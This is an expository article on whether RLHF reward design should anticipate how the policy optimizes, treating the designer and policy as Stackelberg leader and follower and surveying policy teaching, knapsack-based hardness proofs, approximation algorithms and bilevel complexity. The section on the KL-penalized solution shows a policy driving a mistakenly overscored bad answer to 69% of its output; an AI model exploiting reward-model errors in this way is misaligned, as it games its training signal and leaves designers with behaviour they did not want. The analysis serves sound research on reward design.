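# Should reward design anticipate how the policy will optimize? Leader–follower models and RLHF

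## The designer moves first: roles, terms and a baseline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The *policy* is the language model, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The reward model's scores are only a proxy for the *true utility*, which is what the designer or user actually wants from the answers.

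Engineers usually build a reward model as a predictor and count it as good if it ranks answers the way people do. But a policy trained with the reward model will move towards whatever the model scores highly, including answers that nobody compared. Should a designer train a reward model only to predict human judgments, or also to account for how a policy will optimize against it?

The problem is older than language models. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with a teacher who sets a grading policy. If the final exam alone decides the grade, students may skip the homework and cram the night before. A teacher who expects this also gives marks for homework and attendance. She still wants the students to learn the same things, but she changes what she rewards because she anticipates how they will respond to the grades.

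Game theorists describe such a situation with two players. The *leader* chooses first, and the *follower* sees the choice and then makes a *best response*, the move that maximizes the follower's objective given what the leader has done. In RLHF, whoever supplies the reward is naturally the leader and the policy is the follower, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assigns the roles this way. "Responding" is shorthand for an optimization procedure that raises the score as far as it can, so the policy need not want anything.

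### The three steps of RLHF

The standard recipe for language models follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers written by contractors, on about 13,000 prompts. This produced the *reference policy*, the model before any reward training.

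The team then trained the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, and the team fitted a 6-billion-parameter model to comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the policy answered about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels. The reward model returned one number per answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy's weights to raise that number. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The overview *Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes RLHF in the same terms.

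The middle step needs a bridge between scores, which nobody observes, and choices, which labelers make. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

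where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the scores matters. With equal scores the model predicts an even split, a lead of one point means that 73% of choices go to the better answer, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $y_w$ the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one.

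The policy does not appear in this loss. Two reward models can predict the recorded comparisons equally well but disagree about answers unlike any in the data, and the loss provides no basis for choosing between them.

The policy enters in the last step, with a restraint attached. Designers subtract a charge for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that for each prompt the policy maximizes

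$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization of the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty a policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

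This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

or, leaving out the prompt and the constant, $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the solution, put the reward inside the logarithm. The objective becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

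The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the unique maximizer is $\pi = \pi_r$. PPO only approximates this policy, but the formula is still the standard description of the training target. *FestDPO* (2026), a method for aligning few-step generators, starts from the same derivation.

The policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it one point above all the other answers, which get equal scores. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.7, and the bad answer stays below 3 in 10,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, and the bad answer makes up 69% of the policy's output. Yet comparisons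 sampled from the reference policy would hardly ever include that answer, so the mistake would barely lower the reward model's accuracy on them.

Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward and substituted that expression into the Bradley–Terry model, where the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. The resulting method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO uses the policy's best response only as a change of variables. Its criterion is still how well the reward, now implicit, predicts the comparisons.

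### What a first mover gains

A small game shows how much the leader can gain by moving first. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff, and the second is the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader should play Up, because it gives the leader one more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and play Left, the best reply to Up, so the leader gets 2.

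If the leader instead fixes Down in advance and the follower sees this, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 3. The leader gains by playing a row that would be a mistake in the simultaneous game, but only because it cannot change that choice afterwards. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) analyses the same game with the leader's payoffs lowered by one, and points out that stating an intention to play Down would achieve nothing. The leader would want to switch back to Up once the follower had settled on Right, the follower would expect the switch, and play would return to Up and Left. *Commitment* is the ability to fix a choice and not revise it after the follower responds. A game in which one player has this ability and the other observes the choice is a *Stackelberg game*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used the idea to study markets with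 two competing firms.

The leader can do better still by committing to play Up with probability $p$ and Down otherwise. The follower then expects $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so it prefers Right as long as $p$ is below one half. When the follower plays Right, the leader expects $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$, and so gains by raising $p$. At exactly one half, the follower is indifferent, and the leader expects 3.5 if the follower picks Right but only 1.5 if it picks Left.

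The follower must see the odds but not the outcome of the coin flip. If the follower saw the coin land before choosing, the leader would get 2 after Up and 3 after Down, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by committing to Down.

The first mover's advantage in this table reflects a more general result. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved for a broad class of games that a leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as the same player's equilibrium payoffs when both players move simultaneously.

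The tie at one half needs a convention, and there are two. *Optimistic* tie-breaking assumes that a follower who is indifferent between several best responses picks the one that is best for the leader. *Pessimistic* tie-breaking assumes the worst one. If $BR(x)$ is the set of best responses to the leader's choice $x$, and $U_L$ is the leader's payoff, the two conventions give the game these values:

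$$\text{optimistic: } \max_x \max_{y\in BR(x)} U_L(x,y), \qquad \text{pessimistic: } \sup_x \min_{y\in BR(x)} U_L(x,y).$$

The literature calls the optimistic and pessimistic solutions strong and weak Stackelberg equilibria, respectively. An optimistic leader commits to the even lottery and expects 3.5. A pessimistic leader values that lottery at only 1.5, so she plays Up slightly less than half the time to make Right strictly better for the follower. Playing Up 49% of the time yields 3.49, and playing it 49.9% of the time yields 3.499. Her payoff can get as close to 3.5 as she likes but never reach it, so the pessimistic value must be defined as a supremum (sup, the least upper bound) instead of a maximum. The game is therefore worth 3.5 to the leader under either convention, but the pessimist has no best commitment.

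Such ties are almost certain when the leader's best commitment involves a lottery. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves this for finite games whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the optimistic leader has a single best commitment. Either it involves no lottery and leaves the follower a single best reply, or it involves a lottery and the follower has another best reply that leaves the leader strictly worse off. The small game shows why. The leader randomizes to push the follower as far as the follower will go, which is the point where the follower becomes indifferent.

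Moving slightly away from the point where the follower is indifferent gives the leader only limited protection. At 49%, the follower gives up just 0.02 by choosing Left, while the leader loses 2, so a slightly careless follower can do nearly as much damage as a hostile one. In reward design, a leader with a fixed budget may be unable to move away from that point, which makes repairing ties a separate problem.

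Idealized RLHF avoids the difficulty because the formula for $\pi_r$ allows exactly one best response. Two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds that the reference policy gave them. The tie-break therefore comes from what the model learned before reward training, and is neither optimistic nor pessimistic.

### Reward design as a problem within a problem

In reward design the leader's move is a reward function and the follower's move is a policy. Writing $u$ for the true utility and dropping the prompt, the leader faces

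$$\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}[u(y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_r \in \arg\max_{\pi}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}.$$

This is a *bilevel problem*, an optimization problem constrained by the solution of another, inner optimization problem. The designer must solve the inner problem for each reward under consideration to evaluate that reward. Wang and colleagues formulate RLHF this way and cap the reward to limit how far the leader can move the policy from its reference.

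Ordinary RLHF does not solve this problem. It first fits $r$ to the comparisons, then uses it in the inner problem. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much better a reward the designer could have found by looking ahead. In one important case, looking ahead does not lead to a better reward.

### When the true utility is the best reward

Without the KL penalty, if the follower only maximizes the reward it receives, no reward is better for the designer than the true utility $u$. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies open to the follower, and let $U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(y)]$ be the value of a policy to the designer. Any reward leads the follower to some policy in $\Pi$, so the designer can never get more than the maximum of $U$ on $\Pi$. If the reward is $u$ itself, the follower maximizes $U$ and reaches that maximum.

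Other rewards, such as twice the true utility or the true utility plus a constant, may do equally well, but the designer has no reason to look for them. Ties do no harm, because if the follower is indifferent between two policies, so is the designer. The designer does not need to model the follower or know what the best policy looks like.

The small game gives the same result. If the follower has the same payoffs as the leader, it will answer Up with Right. The leader then gets 4 without committing to anything, which is more than any commitment could secure in the original game. The leader needed commitment there because the follower had its own payoffs, which the leader could not change.

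According to the abstract of a research grant listed on Grantome, the conventional, mostly unspoken view is that a designer's goals and an agent's goals should be the same. The argument above explains why this view is appealing and shows the conditions it depends on. The designer has to know the true utility, be able to express it as a reward, lose nothing by giving rewards, and keep the reward fixed. The follower has to be an exact optimizer with no other goal. Each of the following cases drops one or more of these conditions.

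The first issue is what the designer knows. If a learned reward is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ on any output, the policy that maximizes it falls short of the best achievable utility by at most $2\varepsilon$, since the reward can overrate the chosen policy by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$. RLHF does not guarantee such a bound. Designers can instead measure the reward model's accuracy on comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of their labelers and tested them on the rest, whose choices the models predicted 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so by this measure the reward models did almost as well as a second person would have. However, most of the answers in the comparisons came from policies that had not yet had any reward training. The test therefore gives little information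 about the answers that matter once training starts, which are those a policy finds only by optimizing.

Even a designer who knows what is wanted may be unable to express it as a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) considers a designer who sends a separate agent a learning signal meant to reflect the designer's preferences over whole histories of observations. The designer may observe things the agent does not, and a reward can represent preferences only if they meet certain requirements. In RLHF, a single score per answer must also represent the preferences of labelers who disagree in roughly a quarter of their comparisons.

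The proof also assumes that the follower reaches the maximum. An agent that can plan only a few steps ahead may score poorly on the true utility when given it as a reward, and some other reward might lead the same agent to better results. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed rewards can compensate for an agent's limits in this way. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the designer's task the optimal reward problem. The designer has a reward function that evaluates behavior and must choose which reward function to build into the agent.

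With the KL penalty back in place, the policy is also optimized for closeness to the reference policy. Whether the true utility is still the best reward depends on whether the designer shares that goal. A designer who cares about closeness just as much, and would subtract the same penalty from the true utility, can run the proof again with $U(\pi) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $U(\pi)$, and the true utility is still the best reward. For a designer who cares only about utility, the penalty holds the policy back, and a stronger reward would move it further, since doubling the reward has exactly the same effect as halving $\beta$. Wang and colleagues take this second view, which is why they find that passing on the user's true utility is not the best the leader can do. Much of the disagreement over whether RLHF should shape its rewards depends on which of these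 two designers one has in mind.

RLHF may not meet the condition that the reward stay fixed. Ouyang and colleagues noted that one can collect new comparisons on the latest policy, fit a new reward model and train again. A designer who does this revises the first move after seeing the policy's response, so it is unclear whether RLHF designers commit to a reward at all.

A designer training a language model can make a reward any size without using up resources. In other settings, the leader must supply rewards from its own resources, and they must outweigh the follower's existing interests. Wu and colleagues model a leader who has a limited budget for adding rewards at chosen points in the follower's environment, on top of what the follower already earns there. If the budget is too small to make the follower's goals match the leader's, the leader's best option is to work out where the limited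 rewards will change the follower's plan. That calculation can be hard even for a computer.

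## Paying an agent to change its plan: budgets and computational hardness

Teachers hand out gold stars and shops offer discounts to change the behavior of people who already have preferences, using a limited supply of rewards. Zhang and Parkes (2008) formalized this problem in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* and called it policy teaching. The leader provides the rewards, and the follower is the agent that plans around them.

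The agent plans in a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of a series of choices under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s)$ for each state, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached $s$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy here assigns one action to each state, and the agent follows the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

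The leader's reward function, $G$, differs from the agent's, $R$. The leader can add a bonus $\Delta(s)$ to any state, and the agent then plans for $R+\Delta$. Bonuses cannot be negative, so the leader cannot punish the agent. Each bonus has a maximum size, and the leader's expected discounted payments cannot exceed $D_{\max}$. Within these limits, the leader wants the agent to adopt the policy that scores best on $G$.

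### A given policy and the best policy

Suppose the leader has already picked a target policy $\pi$ and only wants to know which bonuses will bring it about. Let $V(s)$ be the agent's expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$, bonuses included. The agent will be content with $\pi$ if no other action does better in any state:

$$V(s) = R(s)+\Delta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V(s'),$$
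$$V(s) \;\ge\; R(s)+\Delta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The unknowns, $\Delta$ and $V$, appear only on their own or multiplied by known numbers. The expected payments are also linear in the bonuses, because the target policy fixes how often the agent will visit each state. The task is therefore a *linear program*, which has a linear objective and linear constraints. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) studies this version, in which the leader specifies the policy in advance. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, by the same three researchers, treats it as a case of inverse optimization, which starts from a decision and looks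 for changes to the problem that would make that decision optimal.

The task is harder for a leader who does not know which policy to aim for, because the target $\pi$ is then also an unknown and the problem contains products of unknowns. Solving a linear program for every policy and keeping the best result is impractical, since an agent with 5 actions in each of 20 states has $5^{20}$ policies, about 95 trillion. Zhang and Parkes instead wrote a single program with a yes-or-no variable for each pair of state and action, 100 in this case, to record which action the agent will take. They solved instances of this size in their experiments. But programs with yes-or-no variables can take exponentially long in the worst case, and Zhang and Parkes proved that finding the best policy the leader can induce is NP-hard.

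The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by *reduction*, which means showing how to rewrite any instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve the known one quickly too.

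Zhang and Parkes showed that the problem stays NP-hard even when the payments are subtracted from the leader's payoff. They left open the case where the leader pays for bonuses but has no limit on them.

### Bonuses as items in a knapsack

The known hard problem here is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight fits within a fixed capacity. In Zhang and Parkes's reduction, the agent goes through the items one by one and takes or leaves each. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter reduction for a slightly different model.

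Their agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and each reward or bonus is tied to a state-action pair. The leader's budget $B$ limits the sum of all bonuses offered, including those the agent never collects. The model assumes optimistic tie-breaking. One of their motivating examples is a navigation app that can offer drivers coupons for trying little-used roads or passing an advertiser's shop.

The reduction turns a knapsack problem with $n$ items into a bonus problem as follows.

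1. For each item $i$, create a state $s_i$ in which the agent can go left or right.
2. Going right gives both players nothing. Going left costs the agent $c_i$, the item's cost, and gives the leader $v_i$, the item's value. Without a bonus the agent always goes right.
3. Add a starting state that sends the agent to one of the $n$ states at random, each with probability $1/n$.
4. Set the leader's budget equal to the capacity of the knapsack.

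A bonus of $c_i$ for going left in $s_i$ exactly covers the agent's loss, so the agent goes left. A smaller bonus doesn't change the agent's choice, and a larger one uses more of the budget for the same result. The leader's expected utility is therefore $1/n$ times the total value of the states where the bonus is at least $c_i$. A set of items fits in the knapsack exactly when the corresponding bonuses fit in the budget, so finding the best bonuses solves the knapsack problem.

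Take three items with costs 4, 3 and 3, values 6, 4 and 4, and a budget of 6.

| Bonuses offered | Total cost | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| First item only | 4 | 6 |
| Second or third item only | 3 | 4 |
| Second and third items | 6 | 8 |
| First item and one other | 7 (over budget) | 10 |

A natural rule is to buy the item with the highest ratio of value to cost first. The first item gives 1.5 units of value per unit of cost and the others give 1.33, so under this rule the leader spends 4 on the first item. The remaining 2 units are too little to buy either of the others, so the total value is 6. Buying the other two items instead gives the best total, 8. Since the agent reaches each state a third of the time, the leader's expected value is 2 under the rule and about 2.67 under the best choice.

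The rule fails because the agent switches all at once. If two thirds of the required bonus made the agent turn left two thirds of the time, the leftover 2 units of budget would gain the leader another 2.67, and choosing bonuses by ratio would be optimal. In the actual model, a bonus of 2.99 for a turn that lowers the agent's own reward by 3 achieves no more than a bonus of zero. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that arbitrarily close sets of bonuses can give the leader very different utilities, which is why they could not use the standard tools for bilevel problems.

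The construction also depends on randomness. If the MDP were a tree with deterministic actions, the agent would follow one path to one endpoint, and the leader could compare the endpoints. Because the first step is random, the leader must prepare for all three states with a single budget.

### Two approximation algorithms

Knapsack is one of the easier NP-hard problems. If all costs are whole numbers and the budget is small, a computer can fill in a table with the best value for each possible amount of spending. In other cases, rounding the costs keeps the table manageable. Ben-Porat and colleagues extended this approach to two kinds of MDP.

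Their first algorithm, STAR, works on stochastic trees, where outcomes may be random but each state can be reached from only one other state. STAR works from the ends of the tree back to the root. At each state, it needs to find the bonus needed to move the agent from its usual action to some other action $a$. This could be hard to calculate, because bonuses further down the tree might change how attractive each action is.

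They do not, as long as the leader never overpays. In the example above, an agent that goes left for a bonus of 3 ends up with $-3+3=0$, the same as it would get by going right. Throughout the tree, a leader who pays the smallest sufficient bonus at every state leaves the agent's expected reward unchanged, so the price of switching to $a$ is the gap in expected reward between the agent's usual action and $a$ in the original MDP. Using these prices, STAR divides the budget into small units and computes, for every state and every number of units, the best way to split the money among the branches below.

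Because of the rounding, STAR can slightly exceed the budget $B$. For any small $\alpha$, it spends at most $B(1+\alpha)$ and gives the leader at least the best utility achievable with $B$. If $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $k$ the largest number of branches at a state, the running time is of order $|A|\,|S|\,k\,(|S|/\alpha)^3$. A leader willing to overspend by 1% can therefore match the optimum for budget $B$ in polynomial time, and halving the allowed overspend multiplies the running time by eight.

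STAR breaks down when several routes lead to the same state, because the state may receive a different share of the budget along each route. The second algorithm, DFAR, allows such overlaps but requires actions to have deterministic outcomes and the agent to act for a fixed number of steps, $H$. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-hard in this setting. Each policy now produces a single path, and the budget is enough to induce a path exactly when the agent's own reward on it is at most $B$ below its reward on its favorite path.

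In a small example from the paper, the agent's favorite path is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the leader. A second path is worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the leader, and a third is worth 6 and 5. With a budget of 1, the leader can get the agent to take any path worth at least 7 to the agent. The second path is the best of these for the leader, and it requires a bonus of 1. The third path, the leader's favorite, would require a budget of 2.

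DFAR builds a list of such pairs from the end of the process to the beginning, throwing out any pair that another one beats or matches on both counts. It then picks the path within budget that is best for the leader. If all rewards are multiples of some small number $\varepsilon$, the list stays short and DFAR finds the exact optimum. This takes time of order $\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{|A|H}{\varepsilon}$ if the process has no loops. DFAR rounds other rewards, and with a budget of $B+H\varepsilon$ it comes within $H\varepsilon$ of the best utility the leader could get with a budget of $B$.

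Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random processes with five layers of ten states and ten actions per state, small enough for a computer to check every path. On average, DFAR's results fell between its guarantee and the true optimum at every level of rounding, and they approached the optimum as $\varepsilon$ shrank. Because the two players' rewards were random and independent, the experiment gives little evidence of how DFAR would perform when the leader's and the agent's interests systematically conflict.

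### More followers, and followers with unknown motives

The small matrix game in the previous section, where the leader could commit to Up, Down or a lottery between them, was easy to solve. In general, the leader can solve such games by finding, for each of the follower's actions, the best lottery for itself among those that make the follower willing to choose that action. It then commits to whichever of these lotteries gives it the highest payoff. In the small game, the leader can get at most 2 by inducing Left and 3.5 by inducing Right. Each search is a linear program, so a game with one follower needs one linear program per follower action.

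Policy teaching has the same structure, with whole policies as the follower's actions. Zhang, Parkes and Chen showed that each policy has its own linear program. The method fails only because there are too many policies to check.

The number of possible responses also grows exponentially when the leader may face several types of follower with different payoffs. Ten types with five actions each can reply to a commitment in $5^{10}$ combinations, almost ten million. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best commitment against an unknown type is NP-hard. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains that this result assumes the leader must use one strategy for all types. It also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the leader can instead offer a menu of strategies and let each follower pick one by reporting its type. *Computing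 Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) lets the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome. It gives efficient algorithms for some versions of the problem and proves that others are NP-hard.

In games with several moves, the leader's problem can be hard even with a single known follower. According to *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015), chance events or hidden information are enough to make it NP-hard. Many of these cases can be solved in polynomial time if the leader can commit to a correlated strategy, which sends the follower signals about what to play.

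So far the leader has known what each possible follower wants and, in policy teaching, which one is present. Zhang and Parkes also considered a leader who has to learn the agent's rewards by trying out bonuses. Only watching the agent is not enough, because many reward functions explain the same behavior, and they call for different bonuses to change it. Their method picks a reward function that fits everything seen so far and offers the bonuses that would work best if that guess were right. If the agent does something unexpected, the leader can rule out the guess, along with any other reward function that conflicts with the new behavior. In their experiments, this usually found the best bonuses within a few rounds. The method assumes that the agent responds to each offer without trying to influence later ones. An agent that thought further ahead might hold out for a better offer.

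*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) studies a leader who must plan for this kind of uncertainty from the start. For example, a retailer might offer a customer a sequence of discounts without knowing which of several types of customer it is dealing with. The leader has no spending limit. It wants to maximize the probability that the agent reaches a target state, whatever the agent's type, and to do so at the lowest worst-case expected cost. The agent considers only its immediate reward.

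This problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. That class, PSPACE, contains all of NP and is probably much larger. The difficulty comes from letting the leader adapt its offers, since each response reveals something about the agent's type and a good plan has to account for that. When Savas and colleagues made the leader fix all its offers in advance, the problem became NP-complete, meaning it is still NP-hard but belongs to NP. A linear program solves the problem if the leader knows the agent's motivation, or if one type always demands a larger incentive than the others.

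### Bilevel problems without special structure

Reward design is one kind of bilevel problem. The simplest bilevel problems have linear objectives and linear constraints for both players. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025) proved in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* that even these are NP-complete when the leader controls only one number between 0 and 1 and has no constraints of its own.

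Sugishita and Carvalho prove that choosing even a single number $\theta$ can be hard for the leader by putting the complexity in the follower's problem. They start from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables makes a logical formula true. They then construct a linear program for the follower whose solution gives the digits of $\theta$ in base 3. For example, $\theta = 10/27$ is 0.101 in base 3, which stands for true, false, true. As $\theta$ increases from 0 to 1, the follower's response runs through all $2^n$ assignments, and the leader's best choice of $\theta$ reveals whether any of them makes the formula true.

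But the same paper shows that a computer can find a local optimum, which no nearby choice improves on, in polynomial time. Earlier work had also shown that bilevel linear programs are tractable when the number of variables or constraints on the follower's side is fixed. Having a simple leader is not enough to make the problem easy.

Harder versions go beyond NP because checking a proposed solution to a bilevel problem requires knowing how the follower would respond, which may itself be an NP-hard problem. In the knapsack problem, by contrast, checking a solution only requires adding up the costs and values. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ captures the extra step. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether there is some $y$ that passes a quick test, while for $\Sigma_2^p$ the test must be passed by the pair $(y,z)$ for every $z$. Here $y$ is the leader's choice, and $z$ ranges over everything the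 follower might do.

Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, use a puzzle about sums to show this. The task is to decide whether a range of consecutive integers contains one that no selection from a given list of whole numbers adds up to. With the list 1, 2, 5 and the range from 3 to 4, the answer is yes, because no selection adds up to 4. Someone who proposes 4 still has to rule out every selection to prove it, and the number of selections doubles with each number added to the list.

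Bolte and colleagues turn this puzzle into a bilevel problem. The leader's variables encode an integer in binary, the follower searches for a selection with that sum, and the leader gains only if the follower finds none. The objectives are polynomials of degree at most five and the follower's variables lie between 0 and 1, yet the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, which puts it at least one level above NP. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, proved that linear bilevel problems are also $\Sigma_2^p$-hard when all variables must be integers, settling a question open for over 40 years.

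The proof by Bolte and colleagues relies on the follower's problem not being convex, so that a search may get stuck at a point that is only locally best. They could not extend it to convex followers. Many standard algorithms have guarantees when the follower's problem is strongly convex, which ensures a single best response that varies smoothly with the leader's choice. Without strong convexity, the leader's payoff can jump even when both players' objectives are smooth.

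All these results rule out polynomial-time algorithms assuming P ≠ NP or similar separations between complexity classes. They do not need stronger assumptions such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Followers that respond with probabilities

In all the models so far, the follower picks a best response and ignores everything else. The policy in RLHF spreads its probability over many answers, and so does the follower in a *quantal response* model, which economists use to describe imperfectly rational people. Such a follower chooses action $a$, with payoff $V_a$, with probability

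$$\frac{e^{\eta V_a}}{\sum_b e^{\eta V_b}},$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a sharper preference for the best action. The KL-penalized policy from the previous section has the same form, with $\eta = 1/\beta$ and the reference policy's probabilities as extra weights.

This kind of randomness changes how the leader should spend its budget. In the knapsack example with $\eta=10$, an agent offered a bonus $b$ for a turn that costs it $c$ goes left with probability $\sigma(10(b-c))$. Offering exactly 3 for each of the two cheaper turns was optimal before, but now the agent takes each with probability 50%, and the expected total value drops from 8 to 4. Spending all 6 units on the first turn makes the agent almost certain to take it and yields nearly 6. With a budget of 6.6, the leader can offer 3.3 for each of the cheaper turns, and the agent takes each with probability 95%, for an expected total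 of 7.6.

The leader's payoff no longer jumps, but this does not make the problem easy. If a bonus is far too small to change the agent's plan, raising it slightly has almost no effect, so a search that follows the slope of the payoff may never find the good solutions. *Responding to Promises* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2024) proves that a quantal response is unique and changes smoothly with the leader's strategy. It also reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding the best commitment against even one quantal follower in a general matrix game, whereas a few linear programs are enough against an exact best responder.

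*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) proves that in games with several moves and hidden information, the leader's problem against an imperfect follower is NP-hard, even if the game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss). Linear programming can solve these zero-sum games when the follower best-responds exactly, so here the follower's imperfection makes the leader's task harder.

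Researchers who design rewards for learning agents often assume a probabilistic follower anyway. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), for instance, adds a bonus for randomness to the follower's objective so that it has exactly one optimal policy. The designer can then calculate how that policy changes with the reward and use this to improve the reward step by step, though without a guarantee of reaching the best one.

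### Which of these results apply to RLHF

The knapsack argument does not carry over directly to RLHF. It depends on all the bonuses sharing one budget, so that money spent in one state is not available in another. In RLHF, giving one answer a score of 10 does not limit the scores of other answers. If the leader in the three-item example could create bonuses for free, it would offer 4, 3 and 3 and collect the full value of 14. A cap on individual scores, like the one Wang and colleagues use, does not recreate the knapsack problem, because the cap applies to each answer separately.

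The KL penalty gives the policy something like prior interests, but the designer can outweigh them by scaling up the reward. The reason not to scale it too far is the reward model's errors rather than a limited supply of reward.

The other results depend on assumptions that RLHF meets to different degrees.

| Hard problem | What the proof relies on | Does RLHF have it? |
|---|---|---|
| One commitment for several follower types (Gan and colleagues) | The leader cannot tailor its choice to each type | Not when a designer trains one policy. Something similar arises if one reward model has to train several different language models. |
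| Sequential incentives (Savas and colleagues) | Unknown motivation, and payments to keep low | Mostly not. The designer sets the policy's training objective and pays nothing for rewards. |
| Bilevel linear programs (Sugishita and Carvalho) | One leader variable controls many parts of the response | Partly. Each weight in a reward model affects many scores, but the policy does not solve a linear program. |
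| Polynomial bilevel programs (Bolte and colleagues) | The follower's problem is not convex | Not in the idealized model, where any policy is possible. Yes, when the policy is a neural network. |

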